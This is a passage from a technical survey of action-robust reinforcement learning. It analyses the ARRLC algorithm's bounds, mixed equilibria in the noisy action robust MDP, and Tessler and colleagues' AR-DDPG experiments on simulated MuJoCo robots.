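In the next episode, ARRLC generates its own attacks. At each step it carries out the agent's action with probability $1-\alpha$ and the adversary's with probability $\alpha$, and adds the result to its counts. Q(κ) needs no attacks, but ARRLC uses them to explore. An untried action has a wide margin, so the agent tries it because it could be very good, and the adversary tries it because it could do the agent great harm. In the two-route problem, the adversary would soon try going sideways on the ledge, because the estimates don't yet rule out a disaster there. This is best done in a simulator, where falling off does no damage.

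With high probability, these values satisfy

$$V^{+}_1(s_1)\;\ge\;V^*_\alpha(s_1)\;\ge\;V^{\pi}_\alpha(s_1)\;\ge\;V^{-}_1(s_1),$$

where $V^\pi_\alpha$ is the return of the current policy against the worst adversary. This isn't obvious, since the adversary's policy comes from estimates and may not be the worst one. But whatever action the adversary picks, its optimistic value is at least its true robust value, which is at least that of the worst action. So $V^+$ can't fall below $V^*_\alpha$. For the lower bound, the adversary picks the lowest pessimistic value in the state, and this can't exceed the true value of the worst action.

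The interval from $V^-_1$ to $V^+_1$ is the certificate. If it runs from 6.5 to 7.2, the policy earns at least 6.5 against any adversary with slip probability $\alpha$, and no policy can guarantee more than 7.2, so the policy is at most 0.7 below the best. ARRLC returns the policy with the narrowest interval it has found.

### How many episodes it takes

Let ε now stand for the accuracy, meaning how far the returned policy's guaranteed return may fall short of the best. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Liu and colleagues prove that ARRLC reaches accuracy ε with high probability after

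$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{S^2AH^3}{\varepsilon}$$

episodes. The first term dominates once ε is below about $1/S$. (Liu and colleagues give the threshold as $H/S$, but at that accuracy the second term is still $H$ times as large as the first.) Halving ε then takes four times as many episodes.

They also bound the regret over $K$ episodes, which is the total shortfall of all the policies tried so far:

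$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V^*_\alpha(s_1)-V^{\pi_k}_\alpha(s_1)\big]\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{SAH^3K}+S^2AH^3.$$

For large $K$, the average shortfall per episode falls as $1/\sqrt K$. This regret is measured in the returns guaranteed against the worst adversary, not in the rewards the agent collected during training.

Such bounds show how the number of episodes needed grows, but they are no use for planning a training run. Cliff walking has 48 squares and 4 actions. With $H=100$ and $\varepsilon=1$, which is roughly the reward lost to one fall per episode once rewards are scaled to between 0 and 1, the two terms add up to 9.4 billion episodes. Liu and colleagues report about 5 seconds of computing per 100 episodes on this problem, so the run would take about 15 years.

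### What the split saves

A PR-MDP is a zero-sum Markov game, so any algorithm that learns such games could also find the robust policy. In *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2020) propose Nash-VI, which estimates a model of the game and plans in it optimistically. In *V-Learning*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021) propose a model-free algorithm. Liu and colleagues, who developed ARRLC, compare it with both. The table also includes AR-UCBH, their model-free version of ARRLC. The table's last column assumes 4 actions and 100 steps per episode.

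| Algorithm | Episodes needed | What it stores for each state and step | Episodes relative to ARRLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARRLC | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | a model of $A$ actions | 1 |
| Nash-VI | $SA^2H^3/\varepsilon^2$ | a model of $A^2$ pairs of actions | 4 |
| V-learning | $SAH^5/\varepsilon^2$ | one value, and each player's mixture | 10,000 |
| AR-UCBH | $SAH^5/\varepsilon^2$ | two Q-values per action | 10,000 |

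Nash-VI needs the extra factor of $A$ because in a general game, the outcome of the agent's action $a$ can depend in any way on the adversary's action $b$. The algorithm has to learn about each pair separately, and cliff walking has 16 pairs per square. In a PR-MDP, the outcome of a pair is a mixture of the outcomes of its two actions, so learning the outcomes of the four actions is enough to predict those of all 16 pairs. Every observation is also useful to both players.

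V-learning avoids the pairs differently. Each player keeps one value per state and adjusts its own mixture of actions according to how well those actions turn out, without tracking the opponent's actions. V-learning works for any zero-sum Markov game, but its bound is $H^2$ times as large as ARRLC's.

ARRLC gets from $H^5$ to $H^3$ by recalculating every value from a complete model after each episode, with margins that take account of how much the outcomes vary. The split equation makes such a model practical, but it doesn't remove the extra $H^2$ by itself. AR-UCBH uses the split too, and its bound has the same $H^5$ as V-learning's. AR-UCBH updates only the actions it has just taken and uses a cruder margin. It is also less stable, so it keeps its old action in a state unless the new one raises the lower bound. A better model-free version may be possible, since Liu, Yu and colleagues report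 that one model-free algorithm for ordinary MDPs achieves $H^3$.

General methods can match ARRLC under the stronger assumption that the learner has a simulator that can start from any state. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, a 2022 algorithm called Q-FTRL. It concentrates its samples where each player has most to learn, so it doesn't have to sample every pair of actions. For two players with $A$ actions each, it needs on the order of $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$ single steps, or $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes of $H$ steps. ARRLC still has the advantage if the agent can only play episodes from the beginning.

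### Whether slips make learning easier

Liu and colleagues call ARRLC minimax optimal, meaning that no algorithm can have a better guarantee over all problems of this size, except by logarithmic factors. They argue that an action-robust problem with $\alpha=0$ is an ordinary MDP, and that ordinary MDPs are known to require on the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

This shows that no algorithm can beat the bound at every $\alpha$, but it doesn't show that problems with $\alpha=0.2$ are as hard as problems with $\alpha=0$. Problems with $\alpha=1$ are easier, because every policy is optimal. ARRLC's bound shows that slips never make a problem harder than an ordinary MDP, up to logarithmic factors. How much easier they make it when $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 is an open question.

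*Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2024) answers this question for a related model, in which the adversary replaces the next state, instead of the action, with probability $R$. For a fixed number of players, it proves matching upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed, both proportional to $\min\{H,1/R\}$. With $H=100$ and $R=0.2$, learning takes about one-twentieth as many samples as with $R=0$. This is because the adversary, when it intervenes, sends the agent to the worst state wherever the agent was before, so earlier choices stop mattering after about five steps on average.

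That reasoning doesn't carry over to slips in actions. Suppose the first action takes the agent into one of two rooms, and no action leads out of either. One room gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other gives no rewards. The adversary can't move the agent between rooms, so the first step matters for the whole episode, however large $\alpha$ is.

For other kinds of uncertainty about transition probabilities, robustness can reduce or increase the number of samples needed. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$ and the uncertainty set has size 0.2. If total variation distance defines the set, the robust problem takes about 20 times fewer samples than the ordinary one, according to bounds reviewed in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026). Chen and colleagues show that it takes at least 20 times more if the set uses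 χ² divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. Chen and colleagues explain that the total variation adversary brings the values of different states closer together, which makes estimates less noisy, whereas under χ² small errors in the estimated probabilities can greatly change the worst case.

Wang and colleagues study sets based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a third such measure. When the set is large enough, the adversary can force any transition that has a positive probability. The agent then only has to learn which transitions are possible, so the number of samples it needs no longer depends on ε.

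### Tests of ARRLC

Liu and colleagues tested ARRLC on cliff walking and on an inverted pendulum, in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. They trained with $\alpha=0.2$ and $H=100$. In the tests, with probability $p$, they replaced the agent's action with either a uniformly random action or a fixed one. The fixed action was a step down towards the cliff in cliff walking and a 0.5-newton push to the left on the cart in the pendulum task. They averaged the return over 100 runs.

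ARRLC earned much more overall than ORLC, a similar algorithm with certificates but no adversary. It also converged faster than Q(κ), which neither keeps a model nor explores optimistically, so the faster convergence could come from either difference or both. Liu and colleagues didn't run Nash-VI or V-learning, so the savings in the table remain theoretical.

The fixed attackers were also weaker than the adversary in the model. At the start square in cliff walking, stepping down does nothing, while stepping right goes off the cliff. On the pendulum, a push to the left helps when the pole is leaning left. The tests therefore show that the policies tolerate some disturbances, but they don't measure the guaranteed return that the theory is about.

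### Beyond tables

ARRLC and Q(κ) both use tables, so they can't handle continuous states without dividing them into cells. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) had already paired an optimistic agent with a pessimistic adversary in continuous problems. Its algorithm, RH-UCRL, learns a model of the system's dynamics and estimates the model's uncertainty, for example with an ensemble of neural networks. The agent plans as if the uncertainty will turn out in its favour, and the adversary plans as if it will turn out badly for the agent.

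RH-UCRL, by Curi and colleagues, returns the policy with the highest lower bound, whereas ARRLC returns the one with the narrowest interval. RH-UCRL's rule would also suit ARRLC. The upper bound from any episode applies to every policy's value, so the policy with the highest lower bound has a guarantee at least as good as the one with the narrowest interval.

In *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) add a safety constraint to this approach. The adversary that most damages the reward may not be the one that most damages safety, so the usual method of adding the two objectives with a fixed weight fails. Their algorithm applies a heavy penalty only when the agent breaks the constraint. They prove that the average regret and the average violation per episode both go to zero. However, they measure the violation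 against the adversary chosen in that episode, which may not be the worst one.

The regret bound also contains a factor $C^H$, where $C$ exceeds 1 and depends on how sharply the motion and the policies can change from one state to the next. With $C=2$ and $H=100$ steps, this factor is about $10^{30}$. ARRLC's bound grows as a power of $H$ instead, but it applies only when the states and actions are few enough to list.

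## An adversary shifts a continuous action: the noisy action robust model

A motor on a walking robot seldom does something completely different from its command. More often it delivers a little too much or too little torque, at every step. Tessler and colleagues' second model, the noisy action robust MDP (NR-MDP), describes this kind of error. If the agent picks $a$ and the adversary picks $b$, the executed action is

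$$u=(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,b.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the adversary's weight in the action, where in the PR-MDP it was the probability of a slip.

The formula only makes sense if the action space is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two valid actions is also valid. Torques between −1 and 1 form a convex space, but the routes in the two-route problem don't, because there is no route nine-tenths of the way from the detour to the ledge.

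### A little interference at every step

Suppose the agent chooses a torque of 0.5, the adversary chooses −1, and $\alpha=0.1$. In the PR-MDP, the motor delivers 0.5 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. In the NR-MDP, it delivers 0.35 every time. The average torque is the same in both models, so if rewards and transition probabilities were linear in the action, the two models would be the same game. They differ when the Q-value is nonlinear in the action, because the NR-MDP uses the value of the average action, $Q_V(s,(1-\alpha)a+\alpha b)$, while the PR-MDP uses the average of the two values, $(1-\alpha)Q_V(s,a)+\alpha Q_V(s,b)$.

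This lets the agent guard against the interference by leaving a margin, even in a problem with a single decision, where it would ignore the adversary in a PR-MDP. Suppose the reward rises with the executed action up to 0.5 and drops sharply just beyond that. With $\alpha=0.1$, a deterministic agent should aim for about 0.44, so that even $b=1$ raises the executed action only to about 0.5.

The largest possible shift depends on the agent's own action, because the shift equals $\alpha(b-a)$. An agent that picks 0 can end up anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. An agent that picks 1 can end up anywhere between 0.8 and 1, so the adversary can only weaken it. (*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) instead adds a perturbation to the action, with a size limit $d$ that is the same for every action.)

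Like the PR-MDP, this model is a zero-sum Markov game, so it has a value if both players may randomise. Deterministic policies were enough in the PR-MDP because its payoff splits into one term for each player, but the payoff here does not split this way.

### The squared-reward game

To show what goes wrong, Tessler and colleagues use a problem with one state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. It is like a robot heading straight for a pillar, where steering hard to either side is good and going straight ahead is bad. With only one state, the players' actions don't affect the future, so it is enough to look at one step.

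Suppose $\alpha$ is below 0.5 and the agent always picks $a=1$. The adversary replies with $b=-1$, so the executed action is $1-2\alpha$ and the agent earns $(1-2\alpha)^2$. Picking $-1$ earns the same, and anything in between earns less because the adversary can push the executed action closer to 0. When $\alpha$ is 0.5 or more, the adversary can bring any action to 0, so a deterministic agent can't guarantee a reward above 0.

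If the adversary instead commits to a single action $b$ first, the agent pushes in the same direction as $b$ and earns $\big((1-\alpha)+\alpha|b|\big)^2$. The adversary's best choice is $b=0$, which limits the agent to $(1-\alpha)^2$. Among deterministic policies, then, the max-min value is $(1-2\alpha)^2$ and the min-max value is $(1-\alpha)^2$. At $\alpha=0.1$ these are 0.64 and 0.81, so strong duality fails.

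Randomising closes the gap. Let the agent pick −1 or 1 with equal probability. Its expected reward is

$$\tfrac12\big((1-\alpha)+\alpha b\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(-(1-\alpha)+\alpha b\big)^2=(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2b^2.$$

The terms containing $ab$ cancel, because a push that hurts the agent on one side helps it equally on the other. The adversary's choice then matters only through $\alpha^2b^2$, which is never negative, so the adversary does best with $b=0$ and the agent is guaranteed $(1-\alpha)^2$.

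(The appendix of Tessler and colleagues has $\alpha^2b$ in place of $\alpha^2b^2$. That must be a slip, since the adversary would then choose $b=-1$ and hold the agent to $1-2\alpha$, or 0.80 at $\alpha=0.1$. Their final answer, $(1-\alpha)^2$, is correct.)

The equal mixture and $b=0$ form a Nash equilibrium, because against $b=0$ the agent can't earn more than $(1-\alpha)^2$ with any action. The last column of the table gives the value of the PR-MDP for the same reward. In that model, the agent always picks 1 and the adversary picks 0 when it gets control.

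| $\alpha$ | NR-MDP, best single action | NR-MDP, equal mixture of −1 and 1 | PR-MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The mixture loses no reward when there is no interference, since −1 and 1 both earn 1. The split also doesn't have to be exactly even. At $\alpha=0.1$, an agent that picks 1 with probability 0.6 still guarantees an expected reward of about 0.78.

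But the agent has to randomise between the right actions. If it picks uniformly between −1 and 1, it guarantees only 0.27, which is much worse than always picking 1. Gaussian noise around a single intended action can't produce the right mixture either, because the two good actions are opposite extremes.

### Which player has to randomise

In the squared-reward game, only the agent randomises. If the reward is instead minus the square, the agent wants to stay near 0, and only the adversary randomises. The agent picks 0, the adversary pushes left or right with equal probability, and the value is $-\alpha^2$. A deterministic adversary that committed first would achieve nothing for $\alpha$ up to 0.5, because the agent would cancel the push exactly.

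The difference is in the curvature of the Q-value. If the Q-value in a state is concave in the executed action (shaped like a hill), the agent can replace any mixture of actions with its average and do at least as well, whatever the adversary picks. If the Q-value is convex (shaped like a valley), the adversary can do the same. In many control problems the reward is highest near a target, so the robust policy may well be deterministic. The pillar is different because the good actions lie on either side of a bad one.

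A classical theorem, restated in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), guarantees a deterministic equilibrium if the action sets are compact and convex and each player's payoff is continuous, and concave in that player's own action. In the NR-MDP, both players act through the same executed action and want opposite things, so the Q-value would have to be concave in that action for the agent and convex for the adversary, which is possible only if it is linear. A deterministic equilibrium can still exist when this condition fails. For example, if more torque is always better for the agent, the agent picks 1, the adversary picks −1, and neither has a reason to randomise.

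*Separable and Low-Rank Continuous Games* (2007) proves that games with polynomial payoffs have equilibria in which each player mixes only a few actions, so when a mixture is necessary, it may still be simple. For a quadratic payoff the general bound is four actions, and in the squared-reward game two are enough.

### What the adversary sees

The mixture works only if the adversary chooses $b$ without knowing which side the agent has picked, though it may know the policy's probabilities. An adversary that sees the sampled action pushes in the opposite direction. The agent then earns $(1-2\alpha)^2$ every time, so randomising gains nothing. *Continuity of Equilibria for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games with Noncompact Action Sets* (2016) shows that, in general, neither player needs to randomise in a single-step game if the second player learns the first player's action before choosing.

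So at $\alpha=0.1$, the correct answer to the squared-reward problem is 0.81 if the adversary sees only the policy and 0.64 if it also sees the action. In robust MDPs, the answer can also depend on what the adversary sees. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet*, Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) give an example in which one unknown number affects the outcomes of two actions in opposite ways. The agent can expect 55 if the adversary sees its last action and 75 if it doesn't. They add that papers often don't state their assumption about what the adversary sees.

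Whether the adversary should see the agent's action depends on the disturbance being modelled. An attacker who intercepts commands on the control channel sees the action, but a gust of wind doesn't depend on it. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a shop that orders stock. Demand may be unfavourable, but it would be strange for customers to buy less because the shop had placed a large order, so the adversary that sets demand should not see the order.

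If the designer isn't sure whether the adversary sees the agent's action, it is safer to assume that it does. When the policy is deterministic, seeing the action tells the adversary nothing new, so the policy's guarantee is the same under both assumptions. The best deterministic policy is also the robust policy against the stronger adversary, which sees the action. Tessler and colleagues correctly call a search over only deterministic policies suboptimal for the NR-MDP, but that applies to the game they define, not to the one with the stronger adversary.

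### Why policy iteration gets harder

In the PR-MDP, each round of policy iteration could switch the adversary to the most harmful action without looking at the agent's policy, because the payoff split in two. In the NR-MDP, the worst $b$ depends on $a$. Tessler and colleagues therefore go back to the general method for Markov games. The agent still finds its best reply as before, but the adversary's new policy has to solve

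$$\min_{\bar\pi}\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\,b\sim\bar\pi}\big[Q_{v_k}(s,(1-\alpha)a+\alpha b)\big]$$

in every state, where $v_k$ contains the current values. The adversary must prepare for the agent's reply instead of exploiting the agent's current policy. If it can solve this one-step problem exactly, the error in the values still shrinks by a factor of at least $\gamma$ per round.

In the squared-reward game with $\alpha=0.1$, the players cycle if we skip the inner maximum and let the adversary reply to the agent's current policy. Against $b=-1$, the agent picks −1 and earns 1. The adversary then switches to $b=1$, the agent switches to 1, and the adversary goes back to $b=-1$. The agent's return after each of its replies is 1, so it never falls to the value of the game, 0.81.

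Smaller steps don't fix this. Tessler and colleagues use a Frank-Wolfe update, which mixes in only a little of the adversary's best reply. They warn that its convergence argument doesn't hold in the NR-MDP, and the squared-reward game shows that the update itself can fail. If the agent always replies with −1 or 1, the adversary's best reply is always the opposite extreme. The adversary's policy drifts towards an equal mixture of −1 and 1, and the update never adds any weight to 0, the action it needs. With very small steps, the agent's return approaches $(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2$ instead of $(1-\alpha)^2$. The difference hardly matters at $\alpha=0.1$, where the return is 0.82 instead of 0.81, but at $\alpha=0.5$ the return is 0.5 instead of 0.25.

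The problem is the direction of the step, not its size. Tessler and colleagues also prove in their appendix that partial updates converge in any zero-sum Markov game that satisfies their continuity conditions, at the same rate as in the PR-MDP, provided that the adversary moves towards the solution of the one-step min-max problem.

The correct algorithm finds $b=0$ in one round here, but it can still return a suboptimal policy, because the agent's best reply to $b=0$ is −1, 1 or any mixture of the two. If it returns "always 1", it has found the right value, 0.81, but its policy guarantees only 0.64. Unlike in the PR-MDP, the designer also has to solve for the agent's side of the equilibrium.

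Gradient methods can settle on the wrong actions while appearing to have converged. Suppose each player holds a single action and adjusts it in small steps, the agent to raise the reward and the adversary to lower it. For $\alpha$ below 0.5, they end up at opposite extremes, such as $a=1$ and $b=-1$, where neither gains from a small change. But at $\alpha=0.1$, the agent earns 0.64 there and would earn 1 by switching to $a=-1$.

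Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, found a worse case in another small game. From some starting points, gradient training stops where the agent earns −0.25, although the value of the game is 0 and any change in the agent's own action would raise its return. To fix this, they add random noise to each update of the two players' networks, so that training samples from a distribution over policies and can escape such points.

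This is a reasonable way to search, but the algorithm averages the sampled network weights as it goes and returns a single deterministic policy, not a mixed one. Kamalaruban and colleagues say they are aiming for more stable training, not a better kind of equilibrium. Averaging could be harmful in a problem like the squared-reward game, where the average of the two good actions is 0, the worst action. Drawing one policy at random for each episode would be closer to a mixture, but an adversary with a memory could see which side the agent had chosen and push against it from then on.

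*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025), a paper on keeping drones apart, uses the NR-MDP as a benchmark and adds the same kind of noise to reach a mixed equilibrium. It solves the game with the soft algorithm for the PR-MDP, but that algorithm's guarantee doesn't extend to the NR-MDP.

### How far a heavier robot resembles an adversary

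Tessler and colleagues connect the NR-MDP with errors in a robot's mass. They say that a robot heavier than its designer thought behaves as if an adversary were applying force in the opposite direction. The idea is attractive because a wrong mass is a very common problem.

For example, suppose a motor pushes a block along a frictionless track with a force between −1 and 1. A block that is 25% heavier accelerates as if the force were $1/1.25=0.8$ times as large. With $\alpha=0.1$, the adversary can produce the same effect by choosing $b=-a$, which makes the force $0.9a-0.1a=0.8a$. So at this $\alpha$ the model covers a block up to 25% heavier, whatever force the agent chooses. In general, it covers an increase of up to $2\alpha/(1-2\alpha)$.

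The adversary cannot always imitate a lighter block, although Tessler and colleagues mention lighter robots too. A block that is 20% lighter accelerates as if the force were 1.25 times as large. If the agent chooses full force, the adversary would have to raise the force to 1.25, but an average of two valid actions cannot exceed 1. The adversary can imitate this block only when the agent chooses less than about 29% of full force.

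The adversary can also, in effect, change the block's mass from one step to the next. This makes the model too pessimistic, but the guarantee still holds.

With a mixed policy, the guarantee may not hold for a heavier block. Extra mass weakens whichever force the agent actually applies. To imitate this, the adversary has to see the sampled action and push against it, but the NR-MDP adversary knows only the agent's probabilities. Suppose the reward is the square of the effective force, and the agent picks −1 or 1 with equal probability. The NR-MDP guarantees it an expected reward of at least 0.81 at $\alpha=0.1$. If the block is 25% heavier, the effective force is −0.8 or 0.8, and the agent earns 0.64. A designer worried about mass should therefore rely on the guarantee against an adversary that sees the action.

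The resemblance is even looser for a whole robot. Kamalaruban and colleagues note that the NR-MDP, like the PR-MDP, covers only disturbances that a change in the action could reproduce. If a load on one shoulder tips a walking robot sideways and no motor acts sideways, no choice of $b$ has the same effect.

Both groups nevertheless train their agents with one mass and test them with other masses and no adversary. The theory doesn't predict the results of those tests for simulated walking robots.

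## Training an agent and an adversary together: the MuJoCo experiments

A walking robot has continuous states and actions, so no table can hold its Q-values. In 2019, Tessler and colleagues therefore adapted their policy iteration to neural networks and tested the resulting algorithm, Action-Robust DDPG (AR-DDPG), on simulated robots in MuJoCo. Their convergence proof doesn't cover neural networks, and they describe the method as a heuristic.

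### Two policies and one critic

DDPG uses two networks, an actor that outputs one action for each state and a critic that estimates Q-values. To improve the actor, DDPG calculates how the critic's estimate would change if the action changed slightly, then adjusts the actor's weights to move the action in the direction that raises the estimate. AR-DDPG adds a third network, the adversary, which also outputs one action per state but is adjusted to lower the estimate. A single critic still estimates the Q-values, now for the joint policy, which is the combination of actor and adversary that controls the robot.

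Let $\theta$ and $\bar\theta$ be the weights of the actor $\mu$ and the adversary $\bar\mu$, and let $J$ be the return of the joint policy. The gradients are

$$\nabla_\theta J=(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\mu(s)\,\nabla_u Q(s,u)\big],\qquad \nabla_{\bar\theta} J=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\bar\theta}\,\bar\mu(s)\,\nabla_u Q(s,u)\big],$$

where the average is over the states that the joint policy visits. The actor follows its gradient uphill and the adversary follows its own downhill.

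The two models differ in the action $u$ at which each player evaluates the gradient of $Q$. In the PR-MDP, only one player's action takes effect at each step, so each player uses its own action. In the NR-MDP, both use the executed action, $(1-\alpha)\mu(s)+\alpha\bar\mu(s)$.

Because of this difference, gradient steps in the PR-MDP reach the equilibrium of the squared-reward game. In the NR-MDP, the players measure the same slope and move in opposite directions, so they get stuck at opposite extremes.

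The critic's target in the PR-MDP is

$$r+\gamma\big[(1-\alpha)\,Q(s',\mu(s'))+\alpha\,Q(s',\bar\mu(s'))\big].$$

This is the target of Q(κ), with the two networks replacing the maximum and the minimum, which are hard to compute over infinitely many actions. In the NR-MDP, the target is $r+\gamma Q(s',u')$, where $u'$ is the combined action in the next state.

The factors $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$ in the gradients may have very little effect in practice, even though they seem to make the adversary learn more slowly. According to Kamalaruban and colleagues, the 2019 experiments used Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by its typical recent size, and this almost cancels a constant factor. If so, $\alpha$ matters mainly because it changes the critic's target and the data.

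In the exact algorithm, the agent finds its best reply before the adversary changes. AR-DDPG approximates this by updating the actor $N$ times for each update of the adversary. The joint policy, usually with some exploration noise, controls the robot during training, and all the networks learn from stored experience.

### Tuning on a one-legged robot

Tessler and colleagues chose their settings on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They tried $\alpha$ values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, and 2, 5, 10 or 20 actor updates per adversary update. They also compared exploration with no added noise, with noise on the actions, and with noise on the network's weights. They trained each configuration with five random seeds and ran each final policy for 100 episodes, with no adversary but with robot masses not used in training. The baseline was DDPG with noise on the weights, the version of DDPG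 that had done best.

The PR-MDP version did best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15. The NR-MDP version often did well too, but a slight change in the settings could change its performance radically. One possible reason is that gradient steps on two deterministic policies are a poor way to solve a game that may have no deterministic equilibrium. With only five seeds per configuration, chance could also explain much of the variation.

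For the remaining tests, Tessler and colleagues set $\alpha=0.1$ in both models. The PR-MDP version used noise on the weights and ten actor updates per adversary update. The NR-MDP version used noise on the actions and one actor update per adversary update, although they don't list this ratio among those they tried.

The Hopper results are biased in favour of the robust methods, because Tessler and colleagues picked the best of many configurations using the same kind of test that they then reported. The results on the other robots are a fairer comparison, because the settings were already fixed.

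### Results on the other tasks

On the other MuJoCo tasks, Tessler and colleagues changed the robot's mass and, separately, sometimes replaced the chosen action with a random one. Both robust versions beat DDPG on most tasks. They usually beat it even without these changes, which Tessler and colleagues had not expected. The PR-MDP version was better than the NR-MDP version on Hopper but not on every task.

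The PR-MDP version failed most clearly on the inverted pendulum, where it did worse than ordinary DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings chosen on Hopper may not suit a pendulum, or that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn to balance the pole at all. The second explanation is plausible, because the same $\alpha$ can be mild in one task and severe in another. At $\alpha=0.1$, the adversary acts about 100 times in a 1,000-step episode. A fallen pole ends the episode, so an agent that always drops it early gets little data about how to keep it up.

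Kamalaruban and colleagues later trained on the pendulum in the NR-MDP and got good results, which they presented as solving the earlier failure. Tessler and colleagues had reported that failure in the PR-MDP, so the later results don't show that the new method would have worked there.

### Taking the adversary out of the data

Q(κ) can learn a robust policy without experiencing any attacks, and Tessler and colleagues tested whether AR-DDPG could too. They let the actor alone control the robot during training and kept the updates to the critic and the adversary the same.

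In the NR-MDP, the improvement over DDPG remained without the adversary in the data, and including the adversary added only a little stability. In the PR-MDP, the improvement depended on having the adversary in the data. Tessler and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it.

A likely reason is that the critic's value estimates are unreliable for actions that the robot never carries out. In the NR-MDP, if actions run from −1 to 1 and $\alpha=0.1$, the adversary can shift an action by at most 0.2, and ordinary exploration noise already covers much of that range. In the PR-MDP, the adversary can choose any action. If the robot never tries that action, the critic's estimate may be badly wrong, and nothing corrects it. The adversary then learns to choose actions that the critic wrongly scores as very bad, and the agent learns to guard against dangers that don't exist.

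If this explanation is right, the experiment doesn't conflict with the theory of Q(κ). That theory requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which is feasible on a small grid but not on a robot with several joints.

### Giving the adversary more updates

When the actor gets many updates for each adversary update, it can come close to its best response to an almost fixed adversary. This resembles the min-max problem, in which the adversary commits first. Giving the adversary more updates than the actor resembles the max-min problem. Strong duality makes the two values equal in the PR-MDP, so Tessler and colleagues expected switching to more adversary updates to make no difference there. They expected the switch to reduce performance in the NR-MDP, where deterministic policies can leave a gap between the two values.

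In the experiment, a stronger adversary reduced performance in the PR-MDP too. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicts their theoretical analysis and offer two possible reasons. Training lasted equally long in both cases, so the actor received fewer updates when the adversary received more. The adversary may also have converged too quickly, leaving the actor stuck with a poor policy.

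The first reason alone makes the test inconclusive. Strong duality concerns the solutions of two problems, and it doesn't predict how close a network will get to a solution in a limited number of steps. A better test would give the actor the same number of updates in both cases.

The tests also measured a different quantity from the one in the theorem. Strong duality concerns the return against the worst adversary, whereas Tessler and colleagues measured returns without an adversary. Two exact algorithms could both solve the game and get different scores, because policies with the same robust value can earn different returns when there is no adversary. In the two-route problem with $\alpha=1/54$, for example, the ledge and the detour have the same robust value, but with no slips the ledge earns 10 and the detour 8.

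The ratio of agent updates to adversary updates is one more setting to tune. Later methods such as OA-TD3 and OA-PPO don't need this setting because they don't train an adversary network.

### Regularisation or exploration

Tessler and colleagues drew their most ambitious conclusion from the improvement without disturbances. They suggest that action robustness acts as implicit regularisation. Regularisation discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, so that it does better on new cases.

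On the robot used in training, with no interference, the best ordinary policy by definition earns at least as much as the best robust policy. The improvement therefore can't come from the robust objective describing the undisturbed task better. If the robust version scored higher, DDPG must have failed to find the best ordinary policy, and the adversary must somehow have made learning easier.

Regularisation could do this by making the actor less sensitive to errors in the critic. DDPG trains the actor to choose the action the critic rates highest, but that action may sit on a narrow peak that exists only because the critic is wrong. In the NR-MDP, the adversary can push the action off a narrow peak, so training should favour broad ones. The data ablation supports this explanation for the NR-MDP, because most of the improvement remained when the adversary affected only the updates.

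For the PR-MDP, exploration looks at least as important. An adversary that sometimes takes over will put the robot in awkward positions that the actor would have avoided, and the actor then learns to recover from them. Tessler and colleagues note that the PR-MDP version beat the baseline even without added exploration noise, and they conclude that the adversary supplied enough exploration. The importance of having the adversary in the data also supports this explanation.

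They conclude that the PR-MDP version needs both the adversary's data and the robust update, but the ablation supports only the need for the adversary's data. To test whether the robust update is also needed, one would collect data with the adversary and train an ordinary DDPG critic on them. Replacing the adversary with random slips at the same rate would also help. Shani and colleagues improved on DDPG without any adversary, though most of their gains were uncertain.

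Kamalaruban and colleagues provide more evidence that noise can partly replace the adversary. They built on the 2019 code and compared three ways of training in the NR-MDP with $\alpha=0.1$: the gradient method of Tessler and colleagues, a variant that looks a step ahead before each update, and their own method, which uses noisy updates. They used eight MuJoCo tasks, half a million training steps and five seeds. When they changed the robots' mass and friction, their method did best.

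They then dropped the adversary and trained a single agent for ordinary reward with the same noisy updates. It did as well as or better than agents trained against an adversary with the standard methods. This suggests that an agent may not need an adversary to become robust, at least to changes in mass and friction.

For each task, they chose the best of 24 combinations of noise settings for their own two-player method, but the best of only 6 for each of the others. With five seeds, choosing from four times as many combinations gives their method an advantage even if the methods are equally good.

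These results favour a mixed explanation. Regularisation is a reasonable explanation for the NR-MDP results, but the 2019 experiments don't establish that it explains action robustness in general. In the PR-MDP, much of the benefit probably came from more varied data.

### Facing a new adversary

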